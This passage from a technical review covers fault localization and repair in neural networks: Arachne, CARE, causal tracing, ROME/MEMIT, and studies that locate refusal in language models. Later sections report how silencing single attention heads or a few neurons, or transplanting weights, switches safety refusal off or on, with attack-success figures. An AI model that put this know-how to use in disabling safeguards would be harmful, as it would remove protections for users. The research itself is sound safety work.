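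Eniser and colleagues tested the scores by slightly altering images that the network had classified correctly, so as to raise the activations of the suspicious neurons. They did the same for random neurons with a similar spread across the layers. In one digit-reading network, accuracy on the altered images fell to between 20% and 23% for the ten most suspicious neurons, depending on the formula, and to 75% for ten random ones. In a network that classifies small photographs, accuracy fell to 20% with Tarantula, 16% with Ochiai and 90% with DStar, compared with 79% for random neurons. Across the three photograph networks, DStar did not differ significantly from random selection.

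Eniser and colleagues found evidence that inputs which excite the suspicious neurons tend to produce errors. They conclude that training had set these neurons' weights badly, but well-trained neurons with a lot of influence over the output could equally have this effect. Altering an image also changes many other activations, and the researchers saw the activations of the next most suspicious neurons rise along with those of the targeted ones. They did not try to repair the network by changing the suspicious neurons.

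### Selecting weights and repairing them

Arachne, the tool that Sohn and colleagues built, does attempt a repair. It considers only the weights that feed the output layer and scores each one in two ways:

- gradient loss: how strongly the error on the misclassified input responds to a small change in the weight
- forward impact: the weight multiplied by the activation of the neuron that feeds it

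For each misclassified input, Arachne first keeps the 20 weights with the highest gradient loss. From these it selects every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. *FairFLRep* (2025), which describes the same two scores in work on fairness, explains that the search is restricted to the last layer to keep it small, so the restriction isn't evidence that errors arise there.

Arachne repairs the network by adjusting the chosen weights with particle swarm optimization, a form of trial and error. It tries 100 sets of values for these weights, then repeatedly moves each set towards its own best values so far and the best values from any set. A set scores well if it corrects the misclassified input and keeps 200 correctly classified inputs correct.

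Sohn and colleagues tested Arachne on three image classifiers that they had deliberately undertrained, with 30 attempts on each to correct a single misclassified image. It succeeded in 20%, 63% and 37% of attempts, respectively. It never succeeded when they picked last-layer weights at random.

That random control was easy to beat. With one image to correct, it changed one weight, while Arachne's full method could change several. Each output-layer weight affects the score of only one label, so changing it can correct the image only if that label is the right answer or the wrong one the network gave. In the traffic-sign classifier, which has 43 labels, about one random weight in 20 meets this condition. It is fairer to compare random selection with selection by gradient loss alone, which also changed one weight per image. This corrected the image in 33% of attempts on traffic signs and 23%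 on the photograph set CIFAR-10, so gradient loss does carry information about which weights to change. But simply picking weights that feed the two relevant labels would also have beaten the random control.

The repairs had side effects. When Arachne targeted images of cats that the CIFAR-10 classifier had labelled as dogs, it cut those errors by 21% on new images, but the classifier then mistook more dogs for cats. Similarly, a safety edit can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

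CARE, from Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, searches all the hidden layers of small networks and scores neurons by intervention. It holds one neuron's activation at a fixed value β, runs many inputs through the network, and averages a measure y of the unwanted behaviour:

score(neuron) = E[y | do(neuron = β)]

Here E is the average and "do" means that the researcher sets the activation instead of just observing it. For unfairness, y is the difference between the network's outputs for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as age. CARE then takes the top 10% of neurons and adjusts their weights by particle swarm, aiming to minimize

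(1 − α) × unwanted behaviour + α × (1 − accuracy)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much accuracy matters.

Sun and colleagues applied the same repair to neurons chosen by CARE, by gradients or at random, and to all the weights at once. They tested it on unfair predictions, backdoors (hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer), and violations of a safety rule by aircraft collision-avoidance networks. The table gives the average reduction in the unwanted behaviour.

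| Defect | CARE's neurons | Gradient-chosen neurons | Random neurons | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness (6 cases) | 62% | 74% | 74% | 68% |
| Backdoor (3 cases) | 99.5% | 27% | 6% | 36% |
| Broken safety rule (3 cases) | 99.8% | 36% | 24% | 74% |

Sun and colleagues report overall averages of 80.8% for CARE and 47.6% for random neurons, although their individual results for random neurons average about 45%. These averages obscure the unfairness result in the first row. Random neurons reduced unfairness more than the neurons CARE chose, but they lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for CARE. The loss of accuracy matters because a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair but useless. For unfairness, localization helped by limiting the damage to accuracy, and a study that measured only the unwanted behaviour would have concluded that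 it didn't help.

For the backdoors and the safety rules, editing the neurons CARE picked worked far better than editing random ones. But Sun and colleagues don't describe matching the random neurons to the same layers, so some of the advantage may come from picking a good layer rather than good neurons within it.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) introduces SHARPEN, which scores neurons by Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among players who act together. Here too, editing the highest-scoring (most suspicious) neurons repaired the networks much better than editing random ones or the least suspicious ones, neither of which gave consistent repairs. Editing the least suspicious neurons could lower accuracy without fixing the defect.

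In a test on unfairness, the SHARPEN researchers also kept the chosen neurons but used a different repair algorithm, with similar success. This is some evidence that the neurons were good edit sites in general, not just for one algorithm. But both algorithms search by trial and error, without gradients, which is much easier with few weights to adjust. The chosen neurons' advantage might disappear with a stronger edit method, as Wang and Veitch's results suggest.

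## Causal tracing and the layers where fact edits succeed

Stored facts make a simpler test case than refusal. When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", there is one right answer, and it is easy to check whether an edit has changed the model's answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for locating such facts and another for rewriting them in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the locations predicted where rewriting would work in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Both groups used models of 1.5 to 6 billion weights, which are small and old by current standards.

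### Three runs of one model

Causal tracing runs a model three times on the same prompt.

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves the activations at every token and layer.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject ("The Space Needle"). The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher copies a saved activation back in at one token and layer and lets the model finish.

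The score for that token and layer is the probability that the copied activation brings back:

tracing effect = P(answer | noise, activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

Hase and colleagues divide the recovered probability by the total probability lost to the noise, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the noised run. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, that layer would score 0.461 / 0.922 = 0.5.

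Meng and colleagues averaged the tracing effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

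### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this account by changing the second weight matrix W of one MLP block. It treats the matrix as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector, and adds a new key-value pair.

The key k\* represents the subject. It is the average activation inside the MLP block at the subject's last token, over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. The value v\* represents the new fact. An optimizer searches for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". ROME then computes the new matrix directly:

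Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the block now returns the new fact for this subject. The researchers use Wikipedia text to estimate the matrix C, which describes which keys are common, and C⁻¹ reduces the edit's effect on them. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1, the edit adds (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*·x) to the block's output for an input x, so the output doesn't change if x is at right angles to k\*. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row.

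On 7,500 test facts in GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. On questions about similar subjects, the right answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer also reached 100% on the original wording but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

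ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives its update for one layer as

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where K holds all the new keys and M the values they should return. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, the two methods pursue the same goal, but ROME forces the new value to come out exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error.

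Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, near the peak of the tracing scores. The researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they had compared two averages, which can peak in the same region even if tracing is useless for choosing a layer for any particular fact.

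### Comparing scores and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. They edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

They also computed the tracing effect at each layer for each fact, restoring five adjacent MLP blocks at a time. ROME and MEMIT usually edit GPT-J within layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

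The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default in this model. Facts with larger tracing effects at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers.

The researchers then pooled the layers and fitted regressions to measure how much of the variance in rewrite scores each predictor explained (R²). The layer ROME had edited gave an R² of 0.947 alone, and the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Together they gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect explained another 0.1% of the variance.

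The result was nearly the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, with an R² of 0.927 for layer alone and 0.929 with tracing added. The researchers tested these facts separately to check whether the original result arose because facts are spread so widely that every layer holds a piece of each. The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of facts, with a wider tracing window, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

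### Five versions of the editing problem

Causal tracing measures how well a model recovers the true answer on a damaged prompt, which differs from replacing a true fact with a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some much closer to what tracing measures, and tested each with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table gives R² for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

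| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Fine-tuning, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Give a false answer | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer the model gave in the noised run | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
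| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | Give the true answer despite the noise | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

For edits that erase or strengthen a fact, causal tracing explained at most about an additional 1% of the variance in edit success, even though a fact's location might be expected to matter most for these edits. Tracing added the most, about 3%, for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing effects and edit success were positively related at many layers.

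Of the five problems, Fact Forcing is the most like repairing a jailbreak, although the researchers see little practical significance in it because nobody needs a model to answer questions about noise. In both cases, the model behaves correctly on a plain prompt, a change to the input suppresses that behaviour, and the edit has to restore it. The analogy is loose, because an attacker designs a jailbreak and the noise is random, but it suggests that results on false facts may understate the value of localization for safety repairs.

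Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where activations carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt is a different problem from finding where a change to the weights will alter the answer most effectively. Tracing addresses the first problem, and editing depends on the second. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at other layers, before or after it. Their tracing results may therefore locate the information correctly without helping to choose which layer to edit.

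### Little room for success to vary

Causal tracing scores had little to predict with ROME because its edits succeeded about equally well at almost every layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Someone who cares only about the rewrite score could pick any of those layers without tracing and lose about four points at most.

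The ceiling also affects how to interpret the 0.947. The published errors imply that rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. If eight of the nine layers scored 98% and the last scored zero, the standard deviation would be 0.31. So layer choice probably explains nearly all the variance because edits to the last layer fail, and the result is little evidence that the other layers differ much.

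Layer leaves more of the variance unexplained for other edits and measures. The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer also appears when the question is reworded. The overall score averages the rewrite score, the paraphrase score and a neighborhood score, which measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. From the published R² values, one can calculate how much variance remains after accounting for layer and how much of that remainder tracing explains.

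| Edit | Measure of success | Variance left after accounting for layer | Share of the remainder explained by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Error Injection | Rewrite score | 5% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning, Error Injection | Rewrite score | 23% | 1% |
| ROME, Error Injection | Paraphrase score | 72% | 3% |
| ROME, Error Injection | Overall score | 38% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning, Fact Forcing | Rewrite score | 37% | 9% |

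The overall score is the clearest example of a measure without a ceiling. Facts edited at the same layer typically differed from that layer's average by 13 points, and tracing explained almost none of that variation. At most layers, facts with a stronger tracing effect had somewhat lower overall scores, the opposite of the expected relationship. Some of the variation tracing did explain came from this pattern, because R² rises for negative relationships as well as positive ones. The ceiling therefore weakens the headline figures for ROME, but the main result doesn't depend on them.

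Fact Forcing looks better by this measure. Tracing explained about 9% of the differences in edit success between facts edited at the same layer, comparable to a correlation of 0.3, which is still too weak to rely on for a single repair.

The regressions mostly compare different facts at the same layer, but someone editing one fact needs to compare layers for that fact. A strongly encoded fact might have large tracing effects and be hard to edit at every layer. Such facts would produce a negative correlation at each layer even if tracing ranked the layers for each fact perfectly. Calculating rank correlation and regret separately for each fact, ideally with a measure of edit success that has no ceiling, would show how well tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

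Such a ranking may not be stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two prompts about the Space Needle gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but an edit has to work for every wording, and the peak layer changed with each one.

### The use of average tracing results

Tracing results averaged across facts may be useful even if tracing can't rank layers for a single fact. Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing the role of early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. They add that tracing alone could not have determined which block to edit, because attention can also show large effects. Editing experiments were needed to show that MLP weights were the better choice.

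Their regressions can't measure this kind of guidance, because controlling for the layer already absorbs anything that average tracing scores show about layers. The researchers advise ignoring the tracing result for an individual fact and always editing an early-to-middle layer. But the default of layer 6 itself came from averaged tracing results. Their study rules out only adjusting the layer for each fact.

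How well average tracing scores predict where edits succeed seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In the model LLaDA, average tracing scores and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In another model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing scores had fallen. Two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing on Dream, so comparing the methods with one another would not have revealed the mismatch with edit success. The researchers chose their edit layers by testing edits directly.

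Choosing layers by tracing can also bring little practical gain. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways of choosing layers in Gemma3. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at layers chosen by tracing and 94.8% of the time at the last three layers. Tracing did better on one test of generalization (75.0 versus 70.9) but worse on one test of side effects (17.4 versus 19.8). The comparison did not include random layers.

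The best layer to edit also depends on which side effects matter. Hase and colleagues measured how much an edit disturbed the model's general description of the subject, such as whether the model still described an island as an island after an edit to its location. Later layers generally did better on this measure, nearly the reverse of the pattern for the other scores. Similarly, the layer where a safety edit best restores refusal on jailbreaks may not be the one where it causes the least over-refusal.

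Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) edits the run of adjacent layers with the highest total tracing effect. In Qwen3, the peak tracing effect moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions, so a layer chosen on a base model may not suit its chat version. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to edit rules at several layers. In GPT-J, tracing located a rule's formula and description in layers 2 to 4 and instances of the rule in layers 13 to 15.

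*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models again found that the choice of layer predicted edit success better than tracing scores did, and it proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) studied a task other than fact editing, solving math problems that contain typos, and found that different scores can conflict. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the layers most sensitive to the typos tended to be those where patching in clean activations helped least. The relationship between sensitivity and repair with LoRA weights changed sign between training set-ups.

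### Why an edit can work where the fact isn't stored

Meng and colleagues had conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of its middle MLP blocks. If so, tracing might find the layer that happens to hold a fact, but there would be no reason to expect edits to work better there than in neighbouring layers. The later finding that ROME works almost everywhere in GPT-J is broader than this conjecture because it includes layers well outside the middle.

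In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose a mechanism. Patching an activation along a single direction, while leaving the rest of it unchanged, can change a model's answer through a component that normally plays no part in producing that answer.

Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

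Only the third unit normally carries information from the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from a run on x = 5. Patching either the first or the second unit alone leaves the output unchanged. But a patch along the diagonal between them moves both by 2, so the hidden units go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network appears to store its input along this diagonal, but the patch changed the output by using variation in the first unit to activate the second.

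In GPT-2 small, the activations inside an MLP block have 3,072 dimensions and the block's output has 768, so changes to the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. For example, if the sentence mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". They trained a direction in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output, patching reduced it by only 14%. Patching the block's whole activation slightly increased the preference. They even found an effective direction after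 replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

The same mechanism can explain ROME's success. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction. When the researchers removed the ignored part of that direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. ROME can therefore create a new pathway through an MLP block even if the block didn't hold the original fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence that it did.

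Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that these directions are illusions. They show that the proposed test would also reject the toy network's third unit, which plainly produces the output. When the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output is removed, the patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the patch in layer 8 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the 47% shift still matters because three components with effects of that size would together change the answer.

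For factual recall, Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and so probably wouldn't generalize. This is a fair criticism of the trained directions, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which used ROME's own edits. The dispute over the word "illusion" also matters less for repair than for explanation. An edit is supposed to change the model, so switching on a dormant pathway is a legitimate way to do it, as Makelov and colleagues point out. But a successful repair doesn't show that the fault was in that pathway.

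The reply also warns that an effect found in a whole attention block may not appear in any of its individual heads. In the name task, the attention block of layer 8 carried information about the order of the names, and patching along a direction in its output gave the expected answer 48% of the time. The success rate was 0% for each single head in that layer, and less than 20% for the combination of the two heads that earlier work had identified as responsible.

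### How settings change the scores

Tracing scores also depend on how researchers damage the prompt and measure recovery. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL to compare random noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Noise produced a clear peak in the scores around layer 16, as in the 2022 study, but the peak nearly disappeared with swapped subjects. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

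Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states it never encountered in training. In the name task, certain heads in GPT-2 small normally give 58% of their attention to the right name. When the researchers swapped one name for another, these heads behaved normally but followed the changed names. With noise, they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that control them fully recovered the model's preference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps also gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible, though they don't claim that results from noise are wrong.

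Causal tracing usually measures recovery by the probability of the right answer, but it can also use the logit difference, which compares the model's raw scores for the right answer and a wrong one. With noise corruption, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. So even the importance of the last token, which seems to be tracing's most useful finding, depends on the measure. The editing experiments are stronger evidence for editing at that token.

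Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that make the right answer less likely. If the damaged prompt has already pushed that probability close to zero, these components can't lower it much further. This could be a problem for studies of refusal, because a successful jailbreak leaves the probability of refusing near zero, and the components that suppress refusal are among those researchers most want to find.

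Many tracing studies restore several adjacent layers together, which exaggerates the peak effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, so the score applies only to the group as a whole.

Hase and colleagues added noise to the subject, restored activations in groups of five or ten layers, and measured the probability of the answer. Their result holds for that form of tracing and for setting activations to zero, but scores based on swapped subjects and logit differences might better predict where edits succeed.

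Patching every component of a large model is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. This approximation can add further error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) introduces a score that identifies components whose estimates are unreliable. Correcting only those estimates gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

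### Compensation by other layers

Localization by ablation has a different weakness because other parts of a model can make up for a missing one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks reduce the score of whichever token is currently most likely. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a model to cope with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) continue this research on self-repair.

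Self-repair may have affected the test in which Hase and colleagues located facts by setting activations to zero. If other layers compensated for the change, a layer that is very important for a fact could still have scored close to zero.

The same behaviour could weaken a repair. If late MLP blocks suppress whichever answer is most likely, they may partly cancel an edit that strengthens refusal in earlier layers. The edit's net effect would then depend on how the later layers respond, which a score for the edited component alone does not measure.

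## Removing, patching and transplanting the parts that carry refusal

Refusal training usually comes late, after a model has learned most of its facts, so researchers can often compare a safety-trained ("aligned") model with a version that lacks the safety training. They can disable parts of the aligned model, or copy activations or weights from it into the other version. The strongest evidence that safety is localized comes from those experiments that switch refusal off or on by changing a tiny part of the network.

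### Silencing single attention heads

The most dramatic result came from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They silenced the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, one at a time. They scored each head by how much this changed the model's next-token probabilities after a harmful request:

score = D(p before ‖ p after)

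Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An aligned model nearly always starts its answer to a harmful request with a refusal, so the researchers took a large change to mean that the model was moving towards compliance.

Silencing the highest-scoring head raised the average attack success rate on three sets of harmful prompts from 0.04 to 0.64, although it affected only 0.006% of the model's weights. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a less safe model trained from the same base, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55.

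The researchers picked the head separately for each prompt, so these figures don't show that a single head is responsible for refusing every harmful request. But they also scored heads over whole sets of prompts. In Llama-2, silencing the same head for every prompt raised attack success almost as much, by 0.63 on one set and 0.58 on another. When they silenced each head in turn, only a few mattered, and the most important was in layer 2. The model's general abilities barely suffered.

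This is evidence of necessity, but it depends heavily on what "silencing" means. A head's output at token i is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens up to that point:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights aᵢⱼ determine how much the head attends to each token. Zhou and colleagues got the results above by making all the weights equal, so the head could no longer pick out any token. They also tried shrinking the vectors vⱼ to almost nothing, which removes the head's output. When heads were scored over whole sets of prompts, this second method raised attack success by at most 0.03, even when applied to five heads. The two methods also produced almost entirely different lists of the ten most important heads.

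Zhou and colleagues conclude that the head extracts signs of harm from a prompt. They suspect that redundancy in the model hides the importance of some heads when only their output is removed. Alternatively, a head with equal attention weights still writes an average of information from the whole prompt to the residual stream, which might disrupt later layers more than removing its output would. In that case, equalizing the head's attention weights is an effective way to break refusal, but refusal may not depend on the head.

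The test conditions also made refusal easier to break. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals and wasn't very short or repetitive. The prompts used a plain question-and-answer layout. With Llama-2's own chat format and a system prompt, attack success rose from 0 to a little over 0.3. Zhou and colleagues didn't try to strengthen refusal at any head, so their results don't show the best place to edit.

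### Patching neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested sufficiency instead. They trained Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion weights to follow instructions, and then gave a copy of each model safety training. They ran both versions on the same text and scored each MLP neuron by how much its activation differed:

change score = √(average over tokens of (a before safety training − a after)²)

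They then had the version without safety training generate answers, and at every token they replaced the activations of its highest-scoring neurons with those from the safety-trained version. Patching 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score. A separate model produced this score by rating how harmful the answers were. Patching randomly chosen neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

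The 90% figure seems to come from comparing the final scores. Measured as a share of the gap that safety training created, recovery on the main test was 102% for Llama-2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma. On a set of jailbreak prompts it was between 74% and 80%, which is still a large effect for so few neurons.

Chen and colleagues also patched lower-ranked groups of 20,000 neurons, and the benefit fell off quickly. The design almost guarantees this result, so it is a poor test of whether the scores predict where patching will work. If a neuron behaves nearly the same in both versions of the model, copying its activation across changes nearly nothing. The same is true of most randomly chosen neurons, because few neurons changed much (only 876 in Llama-2 scored above 0.1). The experiment does show that the changes from safety training were concentrated in relatively few neurons, but not that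 some other edit, such as amplifying neurons, would work better on these neurons than elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues trained only scaling factors in the MLP blocks and left the attention weights unchanged, so any change in behaviour had to start in an MLP block. They note that ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, might give different results.

The same neurons also affect helpfulness. The researchers trained another version of each model to be helpful and found about 15,000 neurons that were important in both this version and the safety-trained one. Copying the helpful version's activations at these neurons into the safe version made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. Editing these neurons for safety could therefore make a model less helpful.

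The number of "safety neurons" found depends on the method. The published version of the work, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, keeps the figure of about 5%, while *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), puts it below 1%. The smallest sets are in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who studied ten models that take images as well as text and found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. They counted a neuron only if fixing it at its average value for safe prompts reduced refusal, and if the effect stood out from that of 300 control neurons spread similarly over the layers.

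Silencing these neurons cut refusal of harmful text requests by an average of 43 percentage points. In Qwen3-VL-2B, silencing 48 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 93% to 6%, which may be the strongest evidence in this literature that specific neurons are necessary for refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, silencing 100 neurons lowered the rate by only 8 percentage points. In some models, the edit mostly removed stock refusal phrases, and the model still declined using different wording.

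The first round of the search found only 38% to 78% of the neurons involved in refusing harmful text. The rest were backups that took over after the researchers silenced the first group, and the search could detect them only then. For harmful images, the same search found at most nine refusal neurons per model, and silencing them had no consistent effect on new images. So a model's refusals of harmful text can depend on a small set of neurons even if it has no comparable set for images.

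Refusal can also return without a full repair of such neurons. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used probes to pick out neurons associated with harmful requests in five models. Harmful fine-tuning then reduced the activation of 44% to 55% of them. A defence that trained the models only on their outputs, without targeting any neurons, sharply reduced harmful answers. But only 30% to 42% of the selected neurons became less active and then recovered. If training can restore refusal while leaving some of the damaged neurons as they are, finding that a neuron is damaged doesn't show that it must be repaired.

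### Transplanting weights

Patched activations last only as long as the aligned model runs alongside. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights instead, which produces a new model that works by itself. They used two pairs of models, each with an aligned model and an unaligned one of the same architecture:

- The Qwen pair has 28 layers. RealSafe-R1-7B, the aligned model, is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with safety training on about 15,000 examples, a third of them jailbreak prompts.
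- The Llama pair has 32 layers and consists of saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B. The aligned model comes from the instruction-trained variant of Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the differences between the two may have nothing to do with safety.

From each of three sets of harmful prompts, the researchers kept 30 that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. The unaligned model therefore starts at about 0 refusals out of 30, and copying in all of the aligned model's weights should raise that to about 30. The researchers read all the answers themselves. The table shows how many of the 30 prompts the unaligned model refused after receiving different parts of the aligned model.

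| Weights copied | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

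MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights in every comparison. In a larger check on the Qwen pair, with 100 prompts chosen the same way, MLP weights produced 61 refusals and attention weights produced 8. This is good evidence that MLP weights are sufficient for much of the refusal that safety training added.

MLP blocks also contain far more weights than attention blocks, about seven times as many in the Qwen models and four times as many in the Llama models. Zong and colleagues had no control that matched the number of weights. In the Qwen pair, a ratio of 61 to 8 is about what one would expect if refusal were spread evenly over all the weights, though refusals needn't rise in proportion to the weights copied. For someone with a whole aligned model to copy from, the result shows that the MLP blocks are the better part to copy, but it is weaker evidence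 that MLP weights play a special role in refusal.

Next, the researchers divided the MLP blocks into groups of four layers and copied one group at a time. These are the refusals out of 30 for the Qwen pair.

| Layers copied (MLP only) | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8–11 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| 12–15 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 16–19 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 20–23 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
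| 24–27 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 produced two refusals on TwinPrompt and one on AdvBench. Layers 4–7 produced one on TwinPrompt, and no other group of layers produced any.

The researchers also ran a greedy search for each pair and prompt set, starting with the unaligned model and repeatedly adding the group of layers that raised refusals most, until they had added every group. They broke ties by choosing the group that gave more answers that were safe without being outright refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches, which is striking because the models had two different architectures. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated at that depth.

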